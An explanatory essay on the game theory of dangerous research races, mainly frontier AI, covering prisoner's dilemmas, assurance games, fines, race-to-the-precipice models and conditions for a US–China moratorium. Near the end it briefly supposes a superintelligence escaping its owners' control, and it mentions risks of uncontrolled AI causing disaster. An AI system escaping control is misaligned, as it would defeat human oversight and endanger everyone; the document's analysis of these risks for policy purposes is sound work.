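# How policy can change the Nash equilibrium of a research race, and the political conditions it would need

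## What a research race is, and what it means to change its equilibrium

A research race is a contest to develop a technology first, in which contestants can move faster by taking less care over safety. The contestants may be companies, universities, armed forces or states. Ordinary competition also rewards speed, but in a research race the damage from one contestant's haste also harms careful rivals, and usually people outside the race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why contestants keep racing even when they fear the outcome. It also shows fairly precisely what a law or treaty would have to change for them to stop.

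Most of the recent literature is about frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, with either laboratories or governments as the contestants. Weapons programmes have the same structure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, includes one in which a defence minister is negotiating a verifiable limit with a rival, while the minister's laboratories already fly prototype drones that can kill without human confirmation. Dangerous biology also fits, because a group that skimps on containment to be first with a result about a pathogen puts everyone else at risk of an outbreak. The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues call all of these "dangerous technology races", a term that *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) mentions in its survey of earlier models.

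### Two laboratories

Suppose that two actors, laboratories A and B, each choose once whether to work safely or go fast, without seeing the other's choice. Each outcome gives each actor a payoff, which is a number for how much the actor values that outcome. The payoff counts everything the actor cares about, including revenue, prestige, the chance of an accident, and possibly the public good.

| | B works safely | B goes fast |
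|---|---|---|
| A works safely | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| A goes fast | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A's best reply is the choice that gives A the highest payoff, given what B does. If B works safely, A gets 6 from working safely and 8 from going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 2 from working safely and 3 from going fast. Going fast is the best reply in both cases, so it is A's dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both worked safely.

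Both-fast is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Nash (1950) introduced the idea for any number of players in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give a test for whether a set of choices is an equilibrium, which is that no player would want to reconsider if all of them announced their choices at the same time. Both-safe fails this test because either laboratory, hearing that the other planned to work safely, would switch to working fast and get the payoff of 8.

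A game with this pattern is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the ordering T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to race alone (8), R is the reward for mutual restraint (6), P is the punishment for mutual racing (3) and S is the sucker's payoff for holding back alone (2). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first ran it as an experiment in January 1950, partly because they doubted that people would play the equilibrium. Holt and Roth note that players in that experiment and many later ones often manage some cooperation, though it tends to be hard to sustain. The equilibrium is therefore better read as a description of the players' incentives than as a forecast of what they will do.

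A race in which each player has a dominant choice is a prisoner's dilemma only if both would do better by choosing otherwise together. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a round of the game gives a payoff of 2.4 to a lone unsafe player, 2 each if both are unsafe, 1 each if both are safe and 0.6 to a lone safe player. Unsafe play is dominant, but both players also do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so a rule that enforced restraint would leave them worse off. Game theorists call this a deadlock. It can become a dilemma if unsafe players also risk losing what they have won. Over the whole race, the payoffs from mutual safety and mutual unsafe play are in the ratio of 59 to 68, so mutual safety becomes the better outcome once that risk passes 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent. Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore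 depends on how dangerous it is.

### A fine and a shared loss

If a regulator fines any laboratory that goes fast an amount F, the payoff for going fast becomes 8 − F against a safe rival and 3 − F against a fast one. The payoffs for working safely stay at 6 and 2.

| Fine | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to a fast rival | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fast | Fast | Both fast, 3 − F each |
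| Between 1 and 2 | Fast | Safe | One fast with 8 − F, one safe with 2 |
| Above 2 | Safe | Safe | Both safe, 6 each |

If the fine is above 2, safe is the dominant choice, so both laboratories earn 6 and neither pays the fine. The threshold is 2 because a laboratory that abandons safe while its rival stays safe earns 8 instead of 6. At exactly 2, a laboratory with a safe rival is indifferent, so both-safe is only just stable. These figures refer to the fine a laboratory expects, so a fine of 20 imposed one time in ten counts as 2. Whether real penalties come close to the real gain is an empirical question.

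If the fine F is below 1, both laboratories still race and are worse off than without it. Between 1 and 2, the game becomes chicken, in which one laboratory races while the other works safely, and each would rather be the racer. At F = 1.5, the racer earns 6.5 and its careful rival 2. If nothing settles which laboratory races, there is also an equilibrium in which each chooses at random, working safely with probability F − 1, so at F = 1.5 both race a quarter of the time. A split between one racer and one careful actor can also arise without a fine. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds this in a model of two states with unequal capabilities, where the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake.

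Now suppose there is no fine, but the danger is greater than the first table allowed for, so that both laboratories lose a further D whenever either goes fast. If both work safely, each still gets 6. A laboratory that goes fast alone now gets 8 − D, so both-safe becomes stable once D reaches 2, as it did with the fine. But if B goes fast, A suffers the loss whatever it does, and gets 2 − D from working safely or 3 − D from going fast. Going fast is better by 1 at every value of D, so both-fast is always a Nash equilibrium. This is true even when D is 100 and both-fast leaves each laboratory with −97.

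For D above 2, this is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint and racing is the best reply to racing. A government that threatened to shut the whole industry if any one laboratory raced would create this kind of shared loss. The bad equilibrium, in which the laboratories race, would remain, whereas a large enough fine on each laboratory that raced would remove it. This result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer adds more than 1 to what each laboratory stands to lose, restraint is the best reply even to a rival that races.

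A's best choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to B working safely. Compared with racing, A gains D − 2 by working safely if B does the same, and loses 1 if B races. Working safely is therefore better when q(D − 2) > 1 − q, which simplifies to q > 1/(D − 1). This threshold falls as D rises, from one in two at D = 3 to one in four at D = 5 and one in ten at D = 11. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the same argument in general terms about artificial superintelligence, an AI system vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They hold that a race between the United States and China to build it would be so dangerous for both that it is an assurance game, and that even far from perfect inspection could therefore support an agreement.

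But each laboratory acts on its own estimate of D. If A puts it at 1 and B at 5, going fast is dominant for A, since 8 − 1 is more than 6. B, knowing this, does best by going fast too, so both going fast is again the only equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma. One sceptical laboratory is enough to produce it, however worried the other is, and this seems the weakest point in the case for treating the superintelligence race as a matter of trust.

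### Four ways to act on a game

Fines, subsidies, legal liability and new evidence that makes the danger look larger all change payoffs. A policy can also change what the actors know and when they know it, change who is able to play, or move expectations from one existing equilibrium to another. Which of these a proposal does matters a good deal, because some of them work in an assurance game but achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

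Information is the clearest case. In the original two-laboratory game, going fast remains A's best reply to anything it sees B do. In the assurance game, visibility can be enough to produce restraint without changing any payoffs. If A moves first, visibly and irreversibly, its restraint makes restraint B's best reply, and A holds back because it foresees this. Katzke and Futerman similarly distinguish commitment devices, which change an actor's payoffs, from verification, which leaves payoffs unchanged but removes the reason to race by making a breach visible. They doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's interest in its own survival, so they rely mostly on verification. Visibility is even more valuable when the same choice is repeated, because rivals can respond to a breach.

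A conditional commitment, a promise to hold back that binds only if the other side does too, falls between the two. If A can bind itself to match whatever B does, B gets 6 by working safely and 3 by racing, so it will work safely, even in the prisoner's dilemma. But in that game A must give up the 8 it could get by racing once B has committed itself. In the assurance game that payoff is already below 6, so A keeps the promise out of self-interest.

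Mergers and export controls both change who can play. A single owner of the two laboratories would compare the joint totals of 12, 10 and 6 and tell both to work safely. Limits on the sale of specialised chips or pathogen samples keep newcomers out. With many players, what matters most is how many join a pact to hold back and how many stay out. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defined a number k, the size of the smallest group that gains by holding back together even if everybody else carries on. He thought that for whaling fleets the crucial figure was how many ships stayed outside the group, because if enough of them hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers is better off for its restraint. A pact among the leaders of a research race could fail in the same way if enough capable holdouts remain, even if every member keeps its word.

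The easiest way to change a race's equilibrium is to change what each laboratory expects the others to do. Roussel and colleagues use the example of two friends with different favourite coffee shops, who would each rather be together at the other's favourite than alone at their own. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so if they agree on one in advance, nobody has to enforce the agreement. A joint declaration or an agreed starting date could coordinate laboratories in an assurance game in the same way. This would not work in a prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

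This difference mattered in the hiring of law clerks by American appellate judges, a case Holt and Roth describe. Each judge tried to hire before the others, until they were making offers two years ahead, based on first-year grades. The judges then agreed to a moratorium on hiring until September 2003. Holt and Roth predicted that this would not be enough in the long run, because a moratorium alone left every judge with the same reason to hire early. Hospitals competing for medical students had solved a similar problem with a central clearinghouse, designed so that taking part was each side's best reply.

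### Why racers ask for rules

Schelling's title comes from a puzzle about ice hockey. In 1969 *Newsweek* reported that professional players went without helmets, some from vanity and some because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said that if the league required helmets, they would all wear them and nobody would mind. Another, Don Awrey, had seen a fellow player's head injury and announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody thought, but Schelling noted that he still did not. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. This is consistent with how they play, because a rule would bind everyone. With the payoffs from the two-laboratory example, a player deciding only for himself gets 8 without a helmet and 6 with one if the others wear helmets, or 3 without and 2 with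 if they do not. He does better without a helmet either way, but he votes for the rule because he gets 6 if everyone wears a helmet and 3 if nobody does.

The same reasoning explains how a company can develop AI at full speed while its staff ask for a way to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described their position as one in which everybody might be safer going slower together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. The position may instead be an assurance game, since racing is the best reply to racing in both games and a laboratory would therefore fear slowing alone in either.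 The games differ in whether a laboratory would still race against a rival that it knew to be holding back. If it would, the rule needs a penalty of the right size; otherwise, reliable knowledge of what the others are doing might be enough.

A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. Both-fast is stable and bad for both laboratories, and the split at a fine of 1.5 is stable and plainly unfair. Nash noted in 1950 that two equilibria of the same game can give the players different payoffs, except in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The payoffs also leave out anyone who is not playing. For example, two shops that would both like to keep their prices high are in a prisoner's dilemma too, and their customers benefit because the shops cannot escape it.

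Antitrust law exists largely to keep firms competing, which makes it harder for laboratories to agree on restraint among themselves. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter collaboration on safety even where the benefit is demonstrable. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised the same worry when he signed the July statement, in a comment collected by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) nevertheless asked the laboratories that September to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify, while insisting that it was no replacement for government action. A public rule can protect the laboratories from the charge of collusion, and it gives people outside the race some say over what the laboratories agree to.

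## Why cutting corners on safety can be the best reply

The two-laboratory example assumed that a laboratory gains by going fast. Around 1980, economists explained part of the reason with models of patent races, in which several firms spend money on the same invention and the first to succeed gets the patent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces these models from Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980), where each firm chooses its research spending once, to Reinganum (1982), where firms commit to a spending plan that can vary over time.

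In models of patent races, a firm gains from speed in two ways. It gets the invention sooner, and it takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. The second gain is worth nothing to the firms as a group, because one of them will get the patent anyway, so each firm spends more on speed than it would if they all decided together. The loss is mostly wasted research money. In a dangerous race, one firm's carelessness can also hurt the others, which these models don't include.

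### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

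A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 but usually makes little difference if they range from 0 to 20.

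Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This can happen when teams know their staff and budget but have little idea how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and a win by an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se each time it wins in a rival's place. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). Safety falls as n rises because a team's own precautions matter only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

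If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every capability, the leader's choice depends on its margin Δ over the second team. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level s. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader has no need to go lower. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

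Safety cannot exceed 1, so the formula for the overall risk of disaster changes once µ is large enough for some teams to reach that limit.

| What teams know | Risk when µ is small | Risk when µ is large |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en) | 0, from µ = en |
| Their own | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ), from µ = en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), from µ = e |

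With µ = 2, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but it can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

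Surprisingly, teams in this model are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Two teams with maximum enmity run no risk in that case, but a risk of five in twelve if they know both capabilities, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Knowing only one's own capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing everyone's. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, for example, two teams run a risk of 56 percent when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both.

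This result supports secrecy only under certain conditions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and use a number, m, to measure how decisive a small lead is. In their worked example, full knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Below that, the benefit of learning that one is far ahead or far behind outweighs the danger of learning that the race is close. Both models also concern knowledge of what rivals can do, not of whether they keep their promises.

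Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's carelessness adds to the risk, the less safety the states choose, because each state's care then partly benefits its rival.

### More racers, more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work. Splitting the same total resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and raises the risk of catastrophe.

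Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win. If winning is worth −1 to a firm on average and a rival's win is worth −3, the firm still prefers to win. This may be why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and build at full speed anyway, though the model cannot show that this is their reason.

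*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the same logic to its extreme. A disaster that hits every player alike cancels out of the choice to deploy, just as the shared loss did for a laboratory whose rival was already racing. But in most races a player's own haste adds to the danger, and the amount it adds helps determine how bad a disaster must be before states prefer to stop.

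*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the parts of the incentive to race. In its model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is their monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead helps in the contest, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. For three laboratories, this threshold is about 8.3 percent. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, danger to the other two laboratories for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. A rule that bound all three to the same pace would lower the threshold to 0.25 percent.

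| Laboratories | Share of computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and chose κ so that three laboratories would spend 50 percent. The middle row is therefore an input, and the other rows are only as reliable as that scenario. The comparison also assumes that each new laboratory adds no danger of its own when all keep the same pace. If each one does add danger, laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

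The two models differ on what happens if one company holds back alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its competitors to slow down too, if its commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint slow rivals only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of laboratories. This always holds with two laboratories, but with three the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four more than eight times. Otherwise the rivals speed up. A unilateral pledge therefore looks much more useful in a race between two laboratories than in a race among many.

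### Who cuts corners, the leader or the laggard?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams can see each other's capability, a race is more dangerous if it is close. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a race can be more dangerous when one side is behind. Its model has two states and many periods. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which rises by chance over time, and at level 3 it can deploy the technology without risk. Until then, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

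What the laggard does depends mainly on enmity multiplied by the performance of its cruder technology, meaning the chance that deploying it ends the race. In the range of cases for which Stafford and colleagues prove the result:

- If the product is small, both states wait until the technology is safe.
- If it is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and then both deploy the weaker version. A tie is more dangerous than a gap.
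- If it is large, the laggard gambles at once. It would behave more safely if it caught up, because it could then get the same performance from a version it understood better.

So a state cuts corners when it is behind, dreads losing and still has a real chance of winning. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

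The later model reaches a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues' because it treats time differently. In their model, teams choose once, and more safety always means less performance. In the later model, a state that waits learns how to get the same performance more safely, so a laggard that catches up has a better option than taking risks. Frontier AI plausibly has both features, which makes it hard to say whether a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one.

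A competitor may rush simply because it believes it is behind. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. They treat this as a case of a laggard gambling under private information, though it is clearer evidence that the United States rushed to build than that it sacrificed safety.

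In the dynamic model, safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back while they are unequal if deploying at full power carries a risk above about 20 percent, but they deploy at full power at every stage if the risk is below about 17 percent. A discovery that lowered the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Gan finds a milder effect, in which faster racing offsets only part of the benefit of safety research. Making that research a quarter more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their pace, but they race faster in response, so it falls only to 66 percent.

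### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make two companies more willing to develop AI carefully on the understanding that the other will too. They identify five factors:

- high trust, meaning confidence that the other will cooperate;
- a large shared upside from careful work by both;
- low exposure, meaning a small loss for a company that is careful alone;
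- low advantage, meaning a small gain for a company that exploits the other's care;
- a large shared downside if neither is careful.

In the original two-laboratory example, each laboratory does better by going fast whatever the other does, so trust alone cannot help. If the payoff for going fast against a careful rival falls from 8 to 5, being careful becomes the better choice for a laboratory that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If the payoff for being careful alone also rises from 2 to 2.5, that likelihood only has to exceed one third. Trust and payoffs can therefore substitute for each other, but only once the payoff for going fast against a careful rival is lower than the payoff for joint restraint.

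Some leaders of AI companies describe a lack of trust. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get, Fudenberg and Koh report. Askell and colleagues add that a company that shows it trusts a rival tends to give the rival a reason to trust it back, while visible suspicion tends to have the opposite effect.

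### What a policy could act on

A policy could change five quantities in these models, some of them more predictably than others.

- The prize for being first. In Gan's model, if a month's lead counted for half as much, three laboratories would spend 8 percent of their computing power on research instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. Making it easy for customers to switch to a later product would work in this direction.
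- Enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and agreement on common aims. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A rival that shared its aims and made the same promise would make losing less frightening, if OpenAI believed it.
- The number of racers. Mergers reduce it, but the remaining firms may also need money. UChicago Harris reports that where there are few competitors, extra resources can improve safety, so a limit on computing power could backfire there.
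- The cost of safety in lost speed. Suppose a unit of safety took only k units off a team's score in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With no knowledge of capabilities, the same algebra gives s = µ/(ken). For five teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, halving the cost would cut the risk of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.
- The closeness of the race. Stafford and colleagues think that outsiders might reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard to catch up or by helping the leader to pull away, and they caution against treating either as a general rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model the race would slow to the pace of a common rule. Real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

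### Does competition also reward safety?

Armstrong et al., Stafford et al. and Gan et al. all leave out customers who would pay more for a safer product. This is reasonable for states building weapons but less so for companies selling software. Buyers avoid products they know are dangerous, a bad accident damages a company's reputation, and injured people sue. If these pressures together were worth more than 2 to a careful laboratory in the two-laboratory example, being careful would be its dominant strategy even without new policy.

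Being first may also be worth less than the models assume. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, which often outweighs the advantage of arriving early. They say they are analyzing the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

But the market rewards only the safety that customers can see. Buyers cannot easily judge how a complex AI system will behave, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm's expected payment is at most $100 million. Competition can therefore make a laboratory careful about everyday failures that annoy customers, but the laboratory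 may still neglect the risk of a rare disaster.

Drug companies are a counterexample, since they also gain from reaching the market early but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Their comparison of two industry self-regulation schemes also suggests that outside enforcement matters. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose real sanctions.

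## How costly a shared disaster must be before states prefer to stop

No regulator can fine the United States or China for racing, so a moratorium would have to rest mostly on each state's fear of what racing might bring. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", where the head of Alibaba had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues described this exchange and replied with a model in which a moratorium can be in each state's own interest.

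### Pausing or racing

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each of them either pauses or races. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth. At Δ = 0 the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
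- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. Each gets −C in a disaster.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead counts. The larger σ is, the more often the laggard wins.
- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. If a racing state wins, it therefore causes a disaster 15 percent of the time.

When W is 1, losing is worth 0, so C = 3 puts a disaster three times as far below losing as winning is above it. Armstrong and colleagues' model in effect fixes C at 0, because a disaster in that model is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

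If both states "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with perfect safety, and the leader is as likely to win as if both had raced. A pause is therefore weaker than a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always builds it, so σ represents how much luck affects who wins.

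Racing against a state that has paused multiplies the racer's odds of winning by eᴮ, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5-fold. If two states are evenly matched, either can therefore raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing while the other pauses.

### Two thresholds for each state

Let P be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Suppose first that its rival pauses. If the state pauses too, it gets P + (1 − P)(1 − W). If it races, its chance of winning rises to P′, and it gets P′(s − (1 − s)C) + (1 − P′)(1 − W). Pausing is at least as good when

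C ≥ W(1 − P/P′)/(1 − s) − 1.

Because racing multiplies the odds by eᴮ, the term 1 − P/P′ equals (1 − P)(1 − e⁻ᴮ). The state therefore pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − s) − 1.

Now suppose that the rival races. If the state pauses, its chance of winning falls to P″, but any win is safe, so it gets P″ + (1 − P″)(s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C). If it races, it gets P(s − (1 − s)C) + (1 − P)(s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C). The same steps, with P/P″ − 1 = (1 − P)(eᴮ − 1), show that it pauses even against a racing rival if

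C ≥ sW(1 − P)(eᴮ − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Both thresholds rise with 1 − P, the state's chance of losing an even contest, so the shared disaster must always be worse before the laggard prefers to stop than before the leader does.

For two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. At C = 3, which lies between them, each state faces these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
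|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is pausing or racing, so this is an assurance game. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 48 percent likely to pause.

Other values produce the remaining cases. Roussel and colleagues call them Preemption (both race), Trust (the assurance game), Subversion (only the leader pauses) and Safe Harmony (both pause). With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give these ranges of C:

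| Leader's head start | Both race | Assurance game | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

With a head start of 0.2 and C = 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader still wins 62 percent of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced. This happens only when the head start is at least about 0.13, nearly as much as the laggard gains in speed by racing.

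Roussel and colleagues think racing prevails when the states are nearly level, because the temptation to cut corners is strongest then. An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because both powers can then get the technology at about the same time and keep the balance between them. The formulas partly support both views. Level states are well placed to agree on a pause, because a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower C between them than in either of the other two rows. But they can easily get stuck racing if they don't agree, because mutual racing also stays stable up to a higher C between them.

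A smaller prize makes stopping easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for level states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More luck also lowers the thresholds, to 0.8 and 2.2 when σ doubles to 0.2.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) offers a simpler test of which game two states are playing. The state that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. Two states at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a careful state facing a fast one comes first only with probability x, which is below one half. If either goes fast, both lose c. A state that goes fast against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average but loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and an assurance game if it is smaller. With A = 10, B =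 2 and x = 0.25, the game becomes an assurance game once c exceeds 2.

Abraham and colleagues then let the contest run over many rounds, with some income from AI in each round before AGI arrives. This can move the dividing line far. Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance of ending without AGI, and a state going fast alone earns 0.5 more per round than it would if both were careful. Under their condition for states that fix their pace in advance, c then has to exceed 6.5 instead of 2. If careful development earned more in the meantime, the line would fall below 2. So ordinary commercial returns can matter more than the final prize, but most of the argument about superintelligence leaves them out.

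No value of c makes restraint the best reply to a fast rival, as with the shared loss in the two-laboratory example. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* objects that Abraham and colleagues describe states that can still choose whether to start racing, whereas a state already in a race takes its rival's acceleration as given. The two models differ more in whether the race has already begun than in their logic.

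Roussel and colleagues get a different result because only the winner's carelessness matters in their model. A state that pauses may still win and thereby prevent the disaster. Fear alone can therefore end a race already under way only if a careful state has a real chance of winning and its win stops the loser from building a dangerous system later. Roussel and colleagues assume the second condition and list it among their model's limitations.

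Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, starting from the premises of those who want to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. These dangers grow with the military advantage the system would provide.

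In their own example, a frightened state might still race. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds. With an agreement that cut the 20 percent to below 10, it would choose not to build.

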